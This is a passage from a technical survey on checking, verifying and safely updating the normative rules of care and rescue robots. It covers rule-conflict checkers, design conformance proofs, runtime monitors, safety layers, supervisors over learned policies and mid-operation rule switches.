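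For example, one rule for a dressing robot requires it to open the curtains within three seconds of a request, and another forbids opening them if the user is undressed. The model checker returns a sequence in which a request arrives, the user is undressed, and three tocks pass. The first rule's deadline then prevents a fourth tock, and the second rule prevents the robot from opening the curtains, so the processes are stuck and the rules conflict.

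Two rules can conflict even if they take effect at different times. In *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) give the example of a firefighting drone. One rule requires it to fly home within a minute of a low-battery warning if the air is below 25 °C. Another forbids it to fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. The model checker found a deadlock when the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the battery warning, because the one-minute deadline arrives 47 seconds later, while the drone is still forbidden to fly home.

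The method, which a toolkit called SLEEC-TK automates, also looks for timed deadlocks, in which time can pass but no other event can happen. In one example, a low battery and a person nearby trigger two rules, one requiring the drone to go home and the other requiring it to sound the alarm. Neither rule has a deadline, so time can keep passing. But in this translation, a rule that mentions both actions blocks one while it requires the other, so each rule blocks the action the other requires.

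These rules don't conflict under Feng and colleagues' definitions, because a drone can satisfy both by sounding its alarm and flying home. The centre should know which interpretation its tool uses. For a robot that can remind a patient and message a nurse at the same time, it usually makes more sense to treat every unmentioned action as permitted. If two actions can't go together, the rules then need to prohibit the combination explicitly.

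### Simulating the rule model

The rehabilitation robot's rules are already in an executable model, so engineers can also look for faults by running it. De Sanctis and colleagues add invariants, statements that must be true in every state of the model. For example, the robot must never have an obligation to open the door and an obligation to close it at the same time. A simulator assigns random values to the conditions, executes the rules and checks the invariants. A separate review of the model, without running it, checks for common modelling errors, such as rules that can never apply or two rules that set the same item to different values.

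Random simulation quickly finds faults that occur often, but it can miss rare ones. A conflict that requires a particular combination of three independent yes/no conditions occurs in about one random state in eight. If it requires a particular combination of ten, it occurs in one state in 1,024, and a test of 750 random states would miss it about 48% of the time. A simulation that finds no conflicts therefore doesn't prove that the rule set has none.

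It can also miss conflicts that develop over time. The model clears its obligations at the start of each step, so the door invariant only compares obligations that arise in the same step. Suppose the centre tested ALMI's rules this way, and the user refused help but got up before the smoke alarm sounded. The ban and the duty to call would arise in different steps, so an invariant of this kind wouldn't detect the conflict.

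Someone also has to think of each invariant. An engineer who wrote one for the door might not think of one that covers sending the nurse both a routine message and an urgent alert about the same patient.

### What the tools found

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including a forest-protection drone, a system that directs emergency patients through triage, a driver-attention monitor and ALMI. They split their team into two groups. One developed the method. The other, which included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The groups then met to run the tool and discuss each result.

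| Rule set | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundant rules | Over-restrictive | Insufficient | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 s |
| Driver monitoring | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 42 s |
| All nine systems | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 | 20 to 46 s each |

These figures add up to 68 genuine faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The tool found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the manual review had already removed them. The stakeholders also dismissed six reported insufficiencies, which came from concerns they had described too broadly.

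The results show that careful people overlook situational conflicts. Each of the 20 conflicts involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measured conditions had particular values. However, the people who judged the faults had helped write the paper, and no comparison group worked without the tool. These judges estimated that using the tool from the start would have saved them at least 10 hours of manual review.

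A later study tested whether clearer explanations help. The original tool listed every measured value at each moment of a conflict, 15 of them in one ALMI conflict. The new version shows only the values that appear in the conflicting rules, which were three in that case. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each resolved one conflict with the old version and one with the new. *LEGOS-SLEEC* reports that they took between 23% and 60% less time with the new version. But each person worked on a different system the second time, and the doctor resolved the ALMI conflict faster with the old version than two others did with the new one.

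### Checking between upload and activation

LEGOS-SLEEC took less than a minute for every rule set in the 2024 tests, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The centre could therefore upload a new rule set, keep it inactive while a checker runs, and activate it only if the checker finds no problems. A minute's delay is negligible for a change to the REM clause, which takes days to approve. It would be more noticeable when a patient switches on silent exercise, so engineers should check the rules in advance with such settings both on and off.

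The centre should also set a time limit for the check. If the checker hasn't finished by then, the robot should keep its old rules, because there could be conflicts or gaps in the part the checker hasn't searched.

SLEECVAL's running time depends on how many pairs of rules mention the same event. Getir Yaman and colleagues ran 27 checks on nine rules for the dressing robot in under 30 seconds, and 63 checks on seven rules for a firefighting drone in under 70 seconds. The drone's rules took longer because more of them mention the same events. The checks found four conflicts and two redundancies in the robot's rules, and one conflict and seven redundancies in the drone's.

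Checking 100 to 200 rules is estimated to take no more than tens of minutes, which may be optimistic. A set of 200 rules has 19,900 pairs, and the drone's figures imply three checks per pair at about a second each. If a quarter of the pairs shared an event and so needed checking, as the dressing robot's figures suggest, the full set would take more than four hours. The estimate is right only if such pairs are much rarer in large sets. But a rule change doesn't require repeating all those checks, because adding one rule to a set of 200 creates at most 200 new pairs to check, which would take about 11 minutes.

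### The number of possible rule sets

The centre could avoid the wait by checking every rule set it might use in advance. If each of n rules can be on or off, there are 2ⁿ possible sets. The rehabilitation robot has nine rules, so making them all optional would give 2⁹ = 512 sets. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take a little over four hours. With 20 optional rules there would be 1,048,576 sets, and checking them all would take almost a year on one computer.

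Exception clauses increase the number further because their order matters. The mealtime rule has three, so there are 16 possible versions of it, depending on which exceptions are kept, if any, and in what order.

If the rules are separate, some faults can be found without all these checks. If the robot can do what it needs to with every optional rule switched on, it can also do so with any of them switched off. The same reasoning applies to vacuous conflicts. If the fixed rules alone prevent an unwanted behaviour, adding optional rules can't permit it. Two rounds of checks, one on the largest set and one on the smallest, can therefore cover over-restrictiveness, vacuous conflicts and the most important kinds of insufficiency.

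This shortcut doesn't work for situational conflicts, as the lunchtime exercise session shows. Engineers could instead add an on/off condition to each optional rule and have the checker search all the combinations at once. This may be much faster than checking them one by one, but none of the evaluations tests it. The search would also cover only existing rules, so the centre would still need to check new ones when they arrive.

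Pairwise checking is cheaper, because 20 rules have only 190 pairs. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose it partly to keep each model small enough to check. However, it can miss conflicts between three rules. Suppose the centre has these rules for a patient who refuses lunch:

- Tell the nurse in person within five minutes, or else send a message.
- Do not leave the patient's room during lunch.
- Do not send messages to nurses during lunch.

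If the nurse is elsewhere, the robot can obey any two of these rules. For example, it can stay in the room and send a message. It can't obey all three, and checking the rules in pairs would not detect the conflict. This is a practical concern because some of the conflicts in Feng and colleagues' study involved three rules.

The best policy for the centre is to check the fixed rules and all existing settings in advance, then check the whole resulting set whenever someone uploads a new rule. Pairwise checks can give the person writing the rule quick feedback, but they shouldn't be the final test.

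### Repairing a conflict

A checker can identify the clauses that conflict, but people have to decide which should take priority. The ranking of fixed, clinical and personal rules settles some conflicts. If two clinical rules conflict, the physicians responsible for them should agree on a repair with a specialist in SLEEC rules.

In Feng and colleagues' study, 60% of repair steps added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. Since new rules are also a common source of conflicts, the centre has to rerun the whole check after each repair.

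ALMI's fall rule shows how a repair can involve an ethical choice. Calinescu and colleagues limit the ban on calling to cases where the user is responsive and refuses, so the robot has to call if the user is unconscious. The robot therefore needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the user responds. They also shorten the ban from four minutes to one. The smoke rule allows two minutes for a call, so the robot always has time to make it after the ban ends.

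Each change fixes the fault it was meant to fix, but the new rule also lets the robot call emergency support 90 seconds after a conscious user has refused, even if there is no fire. The checker would accept either this rule or one that kept the four-minute ban with an exception for smoke alarms, which would also have resolved the conflict. Under the second rule, the robot would respect the user's refusal for longer, but it would also be slower to get help for someone who is badly hurt and insists that they are fine.

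Language models can make this work easier for people who can't read a model checker's output. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu connected a language model to SLEECVAL in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025). The model receives the rules, their formal translation, a description of the robot and the sequence of events that leads to the conflict. It explains the scenario in ordinary language and suggests two repairs, which may add, combine, modify or remove rules.

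The researchers tested the tool with two small groups that included experts in law, ethics and psychology. They put faults into a rule set and gave each group 25 minutes to repair them. One group used the language model for ALMI and then worked without it on ASPEN, the forest drone. The other used it for ASPEN and then worked without it on ALMI.

| Task | Faults repaired | Time | Submissions to the checker |
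|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI with language model | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| ASPEN with language model | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
| ALMI without | 2 of 4 | Time ran out | 6 |
| ASPEN without | 2 of 4 | Time ran out | 8 |

Kleijwegt and colleagues report that the average time and number of submissions per repaired fault both fell by 63% when the groups used the model. The total number of submissions fell only from 14 to 10. The result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the study had only two groups and four tasks. Both groups also worked with the model first and without it second, so they may have been more tired without it, although they had also had more practice.

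Participants found the explanations helpful but said that some suggested rules had incorrect syntax. Syntax errors are fairly harmless because the tool rejects rules it can't parse. A valid rule with the wrong content is more dangerous. The study counted a fault as repaired when the checker stopped reporting it, so deleting the duty to call an ambulance would also count as a repair. The centre should therefore treat a language model's suggestion as a draft that needs the same approval as a rule written by a person.

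### Consistent rules that are still wrong

A robot can obey a consistent rule set, but the rules may still be bad, since even an empty set has no conflicts. If the mealtime rule is read as a chain, for example, the robot only reminds an awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia to eat. This contradicts nothing, so a checker would report the problem only if someone had entered "an at-risk patient gets no nurse" as a concern.

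The checkers also treat the names of events as unrelated labels. If one rule forbids the robot to "contact" the nurse and another requires it to "alert" her, the tool finds no conflict unless the engineers specify that an alert is a form of contact. It can also detect that the fall rule leaves unconscious users without help only if the engineers have specified that unconscious people can't assent.

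Completeness is even harder to check. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they call for formal criteria for deciding when to stop looking for new exceptions. In Feng and colleagues' study, insufficiency was the most common fault and occurred in all nine systems, and this counts only the gaps that the stakeholders had thought to ask about.

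The centre can improve later checks by keeping its list of concerns and adding to it. If a nurse finds that the robot let an at-risk patient sleep through lunch, the engineers should correct the rule and also record the behaviour as a concern. The checker will then test every future rule set for the same mistake, even if the person who wrote the rules doesn't know about the incident.

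## Verifying what the robot does under the new rules

Tools such as LEGOS-SLEEC examine only the rules. They can show that a robot could obey all of them, but not whether a particular robot's software does. Getir Yaman and colleagues ended up with 25 consistent rules for a firefighting drone and a dressing robot. They could compare seven of these with design models of the two machines, and the designs broke two. Checking the rules alone would not have revealed either fault, because both were in the designs.

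Therefore, when the rehabilitation centre changes a rule, its engineers have to check the robot as well. Some methods prove properties of every run of a design or program, while others act only on the run in progress.

### Checking a design against the rules

Getir Yaman and colleagues compare SLEEC rules with designs in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control software. A RoboChart diagram shows states, such as "idle" and "dressing", and the conditions and time limits for moving between them. The comparison works as follows:

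1. A tool translates a rule into tock-CSP, the timed language that SLEECVAL also uses. The resulting process waits for the trigger, reads the conditions and then allows only responses that satisfy the rule.
2. Another tool translates the RoboChart design into the same language.
3. A model checker explores every run of the design and keeps only the events that the rule mentions, along with their timing and the values the robot measured.
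4. If the rule allows all the resulting sequences, the design conforms to it. If not, the model checker returns a run that breaks the rule.

A conforming design can do things that the rule doesn't mention, but it must check every condition in the rule. If the physicians add "unless the patient has a visitor" to the mealtime rule, a design that never checks for visitors will not conform.

The dressing robot's fault involved calls for support. When the user abandons dressing, one rule gives the robot two minutes to agree on another attempt. If that fails, the robot calls support if the user assents. Another rule requires a call after a fall, again with assent. The two rules are consistent, but an engineer had used one routine for both kinds of call and required every call to go through within a minute. The model checker found a run in which the user falls, assents to a call, and then abandons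 dressing while the robot is still placing the call. The routine has to complete the call within the minute, but the tool interprets the dressing rule as forbidding any call for two minutes.

A domain expert agreed to relax the one-minute limit. This repairs the design, but it could delay help for someone who has fallen. Getir Yaman and colleagues mention the alternative of treating the two kinds of call as different events. That seems better, because the robot could then call promptly after a fall and still give the user two minutes to try dressing again.

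The model checker took 14 seconds to check the drone's design against two rules and 863 seconds (about 14 minutes) to check the dressing robot's design against four. A 14-minute check is fast enough for an edit to the REM clause but too slow for a nurse who wants a new time limit right away, which is another reason to verify the permitted range of limits in advance.

Time limits also affect how long the check takes. The model measures time in ticks, and more ticks usually mean more states to search. The mealtime rule's five-minute limit takes 300 one-second ticks but only five one-minute ticks. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest using the largest unit that divides every time limit in the rules. A small edit can undo this reduction. If all the limits are whole minutes and somebody changes one to 4 minutes 50 seconds, the tick has to shrink to ten seconds.

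The proof covers the robot's design, but the robot itself may differ from that design. Calinescu and colleagues note that existing tools can generate code from a verified RoboChart model, which removes one source of error. But *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) reports that RoboChart's own tool produced C++ code without automatically deploying it in ROS, so somebody had to connect the code to the rest of the robot. In *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering*, Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti (2026) still apply the conformance check to design models, again for a dressing robot.

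### Checking the decision program

Engineers can avoid part of the gap between model and machine by checking the program that makes the ethical decisions. Dennis and colleagues did this with their version of the consequence engine, in addition to the trials on a grid. For this check, they replaced the grid with four abstract actions for the engine to choose from. Each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human collides with something, or the robot does. The model checker explored all the combinations, 2⁴ = 16 for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for the four actions together.

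The engine first scores each action by its predicted outcomes for the human, adding 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, and keeps the actions with the lowest total. It then does the same for the robot, using only the remaining actions. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the engine selects an action in which the human falls, the human also falls in every alternative. They also proved that the engine selects an action in which the robot falls only if, in every alternative, the robot falls or the human falls or collides.

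These proofs don't depend on how the engine predicts outcomes, because the model checker tried every possible prediction. Engineers could install a better simulator without repeating the proofs, although a wrong prediction could still lead to a bad choice. But the order of priority and the scores are part of the program that the model checker examined, so if somebody changes either, the old proofs don't cover the new program.

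With one human, raising the score for a collision from 4 to 6 changes no decision, because a collision is still better than a fall, and a fall is still better than both together. But reversing the order of priority would break the property about the human, because the engine could then let the human fall to save the robot.

The same change from 4 to 6 can matter when there are two humans. Dennis and colleagues designed the engine to add up scores across several people so that it minimises the number harmed. With the original scores, two collisions total 8 and one fall totals 10, so the engine chooses the collisions. With the new score, two collisions total 12, so it lets one person fall. The original scores would already produce this result with three collisions, which also total 12. The checked setting had only one set of outcomes for "the human", so rerunning the same check after the edit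 would not reveal the problem. Engineers therefore have to check whether the test setting still covers the situations in which the new rule matters.

A ranking can also fail to produce any decision. In *Evaluating Machine Ethics*, Dennis describes proofs about a robot that follows Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which rank human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own safety. One property is that if the robot chooses a plan that is more dangerous to itself than another, the chosen plan must be better for obedience or human safety. Another is that the robot eventually chooses a plan. Dennis adds the condition that the comparisons must be transitive, meaning that if plan A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If an edit makes A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, every plan loses to another and the robot may never choose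 one. Every change to a ranking should therefore include a check for such cycles.

### Reusing earlier proofs

The conformance method compares the design with one rule at a time. If an edit changes the text of only one rule and the design stays the same, the engineers only need to check that rule again.

In the rehabilitation robot, however, the rules control what the robot does, so a new rule set also changes the behaviour the engineers have to model. Suppose the centre adds a rule that the robot must accompany any patient who leaves lunch early. While the robot is in the corridor obeying this rule, it fails to wake another patient within five minutes, which breaks the mealtime rule even though that rule hasn't changed. The engineers therefore have to check all nine rules again, or show that the new behaviour can't affect some of them. At the dressing robot's average of about 216 seconds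 per rule, nine checks would take about 32 minutes on one server. The checks are independent, so the centre could run them in parallel.

If engineers store the checks with the design, they do not have to write them again. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a language for doing this in RoboChart. An engineer can assert that the design never deadlocks or that it can reach a given state, and can set constants for each check. The centre could store one assertion about waking patients and check it with limits of three, four and five minutes. Writing simple assertions takes little knowledge of the underlying mathematics, but comparing a design with a detailed specification requires an expert.

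Compositional verification divides the proof among the robot's components. Each component has a contract that specifies assumptions about the component's inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Engineers verify each component against its contract, then derive a property of the whole robot from the contracts. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* develops a calculus for this derivation and allows different verification methods for different ROS components.

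The care robot could have these contracts for a patient at risk of hypoglycaemia:

- The monitor reports the risk to the enforcer within 10 seconds of a low reading.
- The enforcer issues the obligation to alert the nurse within 1 second of the report.
- The executor sends the message within 20 seconds, provided no other message is waiting.

Together, the monitor, enforcer and executor guarantee a message within 31 seconds, as long as no other message is waiting. If the physicians upload a new rule file, the proofs about the monitor and executor still hold, but the engineers have to verify the enforcer again. They also have to check that the executor's assumption still holds, because a new rule that sends the nurse routine messages at lunch could leave one waiting when the urgent alert arrives.

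Engineers can check probabilistic guarantees with runtime quantitative verification, which updates a probabilistic model with data from the working robot and checks it again. They can save time by deriving a formula in advance. Suppose a nurse answers any one alert in time with probability p, and the robot sends up to two. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a timely answer is 1 − (1 − p)², which is 0.99 when p is 0.9. If the ward gets busier and p drops to 0.7, the result falls to 0.91, which would violate a requirement of 0.95. A rule that adds a third alert changes the formula to 1 − (1 − p)³, which raises the result to 0.973. Recalculating takes almost no time, but somebody has to justify the new formula. The attempts might not be independent, since a nurse dealing with an emergency could miss all three alerts.

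*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) reuses a design model in another way, to work out what a robot can still do while it is operating. The example is a rover that inspects radiation levels in a simulated nuclear waste store. If it finds high radiation, it must return to the entrance and abort its mission. The software compares each event with the model and rejects any that the model doesn't allow. If the event is allowed, the software examines every future the model still permits and reports whether a property is now certain to hold, certain to fail, or undecided.

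After a dangerous reading, the software concluded that the rover could not complete its mission, and the rover aborted two events later. In a normal mission, the software concluded eight events before the end that the rover had covered all the waypoints. Across 27 runs, monitoring took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event. The predictions depend on the rover following the model, so they can't account for a broken wheel or a faulty sensor.

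Ferrando and colleagues also measured how the cost grows, using artificial models with many connections between states.

| States in the model | Preparation before monitoring | Time per event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 seconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 50 | 1.8 seconds | 8 milliseconds |
| 100 | 25 seconds | 66 milliseconds |
| 200 | About 6.5 minutes | 700 to 760 milliseconds |

If a rule change altered the model, the preparation would have to be repeated. Doubling the model from 100 to 200 states made the preparation almost 16 times slower, so a robot with a large model would need smaller models of its separate parts or a faster method. The centre could do the preparation on another computer while the robot continued under its old rules. The delay at each event is harder to avoid. A delay of 0.7 seconds matters little when the limit is five minutes, but it would be too long for a robot about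 to bump into someone.

### What a monitor can enforce

The software on the rover only reports problems, and Ferrando and colleagues leave enforcement to future work. How much a monitor can enforce depends on what it can do to the robot. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's actions and halts the program when the next action would break the policy. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise his result as showing that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

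The monitor has to decide using only what has happened so far. It can prevent a forbidden run only if the run becomes unacceptable at a definite moment, as with a safety property. "The robot eventually alerts the nurse" has no such moment, because the robot could still send the alert no matter how long it has waited, and halting the robot would prevent it from doing so.

Although "alert the nurse within 5 minutes" is formally a safety property, a monitor that can only halt the robot can't enforce it either. If the robot hasn't alerted the nurse after 4 minutes 59 seconds, halting it won't prevent the violation, because the deadline will still pass. Being a safety property is therefore necessary for this kind of enforcement but not sufficient. Basin and colleagues refine Schneider's analysis by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage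 of time.

Later researchers proved that monitors can enforce some non-safety properties if they can also suppress individual actions and insert new ones. The following table applies this difference to two of the care robot's rules.

| What the monitor can do | "Never wake a patient in REM sleep" | "Alert the nurse within 5 minutes" |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the robot | Enforceable, but the robot stops all its other work | Not enforceable |
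| Suppress an action | Enforceable, and the robot can continue with other tasks | Not enforceable |
| Insert an action | No help, because the rule requires the robot not to act | Enforceable if the robot can still send messages |

The monitor has to insert the alert early enough to leave time for repeated attempts. If each attempt can take 20 seconds and the monitor allows three, it has to start after four minutes. Even then, it can guarantee only that the robot sends the alert, unless the engineers assume that at least one attempt reaches a nurse. The rehabilitation robot's prototype, which has no time limits, could not enforce this rule as written.

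An inserting monitor can also enforce an "eventually" rule, though in practice the engineers must choose a deadline. For example, the monitor might send the alert after ten minutes if the robot has not done so. This is stricter than the original rule, which allows an alert after eleven minutes.

An alert that the monitor inserts to satisfy the mealtime rule might break a rule about privacy or silence, so the engineers have to verify the monitor's interventions along with the robot's ordinary behaviour. When the centre changes a rule, it also has to replace the part of the monitor that enforces that rule. Otherwise the monitor might keep blocking an action that the new rules require.

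### A safety layer that doesn't depend on the ethical rules

Some guarantees are too important to depend on a rule file that people often edit. Engineers can enforce these in a separate safety layer between the rest of the software and the motors. The layer checks each command against its own sensor data and reduces or blocks any that would be unsafe.

Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025) followed this approach for an agricultural robot that works near people. They derived safety requirements from a hazard analysis, then built a formal model of the safety controller to verify its behaviour. They continued verification while the robot was running. Because the safety controller has its own model, engineers can verify it without modelling everything else the robot does.

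A simple example is a layer that limits a care robot's speed near people. If the robot is moving at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate of a, it travels vt + v²/(2a) before it stops. The layer has to keep this distance below d, the free distance to the nearest person. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 1 metre per second squared and half a metre of free space, the highest safe speed is about 0.82 metres per second. If the planner outputs a speed of 1.5 metres per second, the layer reduces it to 0.82.

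The proof has to cover every possible sequence of commands from the layer above, so it doesn't include the rule set R. The physicians can delete the REM clause, reverse the order of the exceptions or upload a file full of mistakes, and the robot will still be able to stop before it hits a person who is standing still. The proof does depend on the brakes, the distance sensor and the assumption that no other software can control the motors. A rule change that comes with new equipment, such as a heavy lunch tray, could therefore invalidate the proof by making the robot slower to stop.

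The layer can't hold every important guarantee.

| Guarantee | Does it belong in the safety layer? |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe speed near people | Yes. It depends only on motion and distance. |
| Limit the force of the arm | Yes, if the layer can measure and limit the force. |
| Alert the nurse about hypoglycaemia | Only if the layer has glucose data and its own way to send messages. |
| Never wake a patient in REM sleep | No, because the physicians want to be able to change it. |
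| Share data only with consent | No. It depends on who is asking and what the patient has agreed to. |
| Remind every patient who is not ready for lunch | No. The layer can block movements, but it can't plan a visit. |

Putting the hypoglycaemia alert in the layer would protect it from faulty edits even better than a separate fixed rule does. But the layer would then need medical data, a threshold for low glucose and a connection to the nurses. Each addition would make the proof longer and create another reason to change software that is supposed to stay the same. A small separate program that only monitors glucose and sends alerts, with its own proof, would avoid complicating the speed limit.

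The layer can also prevent the robot from obeying its ethical rules. For example, a layer that forbids all collisions would stop the consequence engine from moving the robot into the path of someone heading for the hole. The designers would have to decide whether to allow an exception, and any exception would make the layer depend on the robot's prediction that the person is about to fall.

In the rehabilitation centre, the layer might stop the robot in a crowded corridor when it is due to wake a patient. The speed limit holds regardless of the mealtime rule, but the robot's ability to carry out that rule depends on the layer. To prove that the robot reaches a patient within five minutes, engineers therefore have to include the layer in their model. If they later make the layer more cautious, they have to check the mealtime rule again, even though nobody has edited it.

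### Supervising a learned controller

Some robots learn by trial and error through reinforcement learning, in which a program receives rewards for good results and gradually learns a policy that determines the action to take in each situation. The policy may consist of millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to an ethical rule, so deleting the REM clause would mean training the policy again.

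*Enforcing Ethical Goals over Reinforcement-Learning Policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori, 2022) instead places a normative supervisor over the trained policy. The supervisor stores the norms as explicit logical rules and identifies which available actions comply with them. The policy then chooses the best compliant action. If none complies, the supervisor looks for the least serious violation. People change the norms by editing the supervisor's rules, without changing the policy.

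In one version of a test using the arcade game Pac-Man, the researchers forbade the player to eat ghosts, although the game awards points for it. A player that complies gives up those points, so the norm itself causes some loss of performance. The player's policy can also lose points unnecessarily, because it was learned without the norm and may keep chasing ghosts that the supervisor blocks it from eating.

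Suppose a care robot's policy gives a value of 9 to waking a patient now, 6 to returning later and 5 to informing the nurse. If the patient is in REM sleep and a new rule forbids waking her, the supervisor removes the first option and the robot returns later. This appears to lose 3 points of value. But the 6 for returning later may assume that the robot can wake her then. If she is still in REM sleep, the supervisor will block it again. Informing the nurse might have been the better choice from the start, but the policy's values don't account for the new rule.

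Neufeld addressed this in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) by also using the supervisor during training, to penalise actions that break a norm. A policy trained this way can learn to avoid situations where it would have to break one. However, changing a rule may then require more training, as with any robot trained on its rules. The care robot could combine the two methods by training the policy on rules that rarely change and leaving the others to the supervisor.

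It is hard to tell how much a supervisor would reduce the robot's performance on a ward. Points in Pac-Man don't translate into missed meals or delayed calls to a nurse, and Dennis notes that machine ethics has few standard examples and no widely accepted benchmarks. The centre would have to measure the effect itself, for instance by comparing how many patients get lunch on time with and without each new rule.

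The proof for a supervised policy resembles the one for the safety layer. If the supervisor correctly identifies every forbidden action and always has a permitted one available, the robot never performs a forbidden action, whatever the policy has learned. The second condition is difficult to meet because a supervisor that checks only the next action might let the robot enter a room where staying would break one rule and leaving would break another. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the consequence engine has the same limitation, since it predicts the results of one action at a time. A model of the robot's possible futures, like the one Ferrando and colleagues use for the rover, could help the supervisor keep the robot out of such rooms, but engineers would have to update the model whenever the rules change.

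## Switching from old rules to new while the robot is working

A robot can pass every check under both its old rules and its new ones and still get stuck during the switch. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in the design of a body sensor network, a set of wearable sensors that sends a patient's vital signs to a central hub. The network isn't a robot, but the rehabilitation robot depends on a similar stream of data from each patient's smartwatch.

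Patients can consent to full or partial monitoring, and can change their minds. Silva Junior and colleagues describe a case where the system has started tracking a patient outdoors when a new consent profile arrives that permits only partial tracking. One rule forbids outdoor tracking once the partial profile applies. Another requires the system to carry out the outdoor task within 300 seconds of starting it. The system breaks the first rule if it continues and the second if it stops, so its controller blocks. The researchers found the conflict by running LEGOS-SLEEC on the design, so no patient was affected.

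Two requirements engineers and the network's system engineer then discussed repairs, with no patients taking part. The system engineer ruled out switching off the sensors because that would undermine the network's main function. The group agreed that the system would anonymise the data and transmit it differently under the partial profile, and they removed the rule against outdoor tracking. This ends the deadlock, but a patient who has withdrawn her consent is still wearing working sensors outdoors. They had also listed the option of continuing to collect data but suspending its use, which would respect her wishes more closely.

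### Why two sound rule sets can fail together

A proof about a rule set covers only runs in which the robot follows that set from the start. If the centre replaces the rules at 12:33, the robot's run begins under the old rules and ends under the new ones. That run may be in neither B(R_old) nor B(R_new), the sets of behaviours the old and new rules permit, in which case neither proof covers it. Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger (2021), in *Live Synthesis*, identify the same gap in formal methods generally. Engineers usually analyse each version of a system in isolation, assuming that nothing happened before its first state.

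The mealtime rule can fail in this way. The robot spends five minutes trying to wake a sleeping patient, then alerts the nurse. Suppose the physicians replace this rule with "when lunch begins and the patient is asleep, let them sleep and inform the nurse at once". Lunch begins at 12:30, so under either rule the nurse hears about every patient who is still asleep at 12:35. But if the switch happens at 12:33, the robot drops the old rule before the alert is due, and the new rule applies only at the start of lunch, which has passed. The robot therefore never tells the nurse about the patient, although it would have done so under either rule alone.

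### Three minutes into a five-minute order

The order to wake the patient is a pending obligation, one the robot has to fulfil but hasn't yet. The centre needs a policy for such obligations, and it has three main options. The robot can fulfil the obligation under the old rule, drop it, or re-evaluate the patient's situation under the new rule.

In this example, a patient is asleep at 12:30. She is not in REM sleep or at risk of hypoglycaemia, and she doesn't wake up whatever the robot does. The robot has until 12:35 to wake her, but at 12:33 a new rule set replaces the old one. The following table shows when the nurse hears about her under three possible new rule sets. If the robot re-evaluates, the result also depends on whether it measures the new time limit from the switch or from 12:30.

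| Policy | New rule still allows 5 minutes | New rule allows 2 minutes | New rule: let her sleep and inform the nurse at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish under the old rule | 12:35 | 12:35 | 12:35, after two more minutes of trying to wake her |
| Drop the obligation | Never | Never | Never |
| Re-evaluate, clock restarts at 12:33 | 12:38 | 12:35 | 12:33 |
| Re-evaluate, clock runs from 12:30 | 12:35 | 12:33, a minute late | 12:33 |

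The edit in the first column could be unrelated to this patient, such as deleting the REM clause. It would still delay her alert by three minutes if the robot restarted its clock. A series of edits could delay the alert much longer. If a new upload arrived every four minutes and the robot restarted the clock each time, the clock would never reach five minutes.

Keeping the original clock avoids this but can create an obligation that is already overdue when it arises, as in the second column. The robot should then act immediately and log that the switch caused the delay.

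Finishing under the old rule is the most predictable policy, because the nurse gets her alert at 12:35 in every column. But the robot may go on doing what the new rule was meant to stop. If the physicians banned waking the patient because a new medication makes sudden waking dangerous, two more minutes of attempts could cause harm.

Dropping the obligation is the worst choice here, but it is the right choice in some other cases. For example, if a patient withdraws her consent while the robot is preparing to send her training data to someone, the robot should cancel the message.

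A sensible default for the centre is to re-evaluate obligations with the original clock, except for duties to call for help. The robot should finish those unless the new rules have it call sooner. Whoever writes a rule change could override the default for particular obligations.

Otherwise, the software may make this choice by accident. In De Sanctis and colleagues' system, the enforcer sends each obligation to the executor with any time limit and fallback. Loading a new rule file doesn't by itself cancel an order the executor already has, so the robot might finish the old obligation and also receive a new one. The nurse could then get a message at 12:33 that the patient is asleep, and an alert at 12:35 because the robot failed to wake the patient.

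The opposite problem is also possible. The monitor triggers a new evaluation when a condition changes, and no condition changes while a patient sleeps soundly. Uploading new rules should therefore trigger an evaluation itself.

### Abrogation and annulment

Legislators also have to decide what happens to duties that arose under a law they remove. Abrogation usually ends the law from that point on but leaves its earlier effects in place. Annulment treats the law as if it had never been valid, so its past effects are cancelled too. In *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo modelled both in a version of defeasible logic, in which a rule's conclusion stands unless a stronger rule defeats it. They added time to the logic because theories of belief revision, like the one by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, had difficulty capturing the difference.

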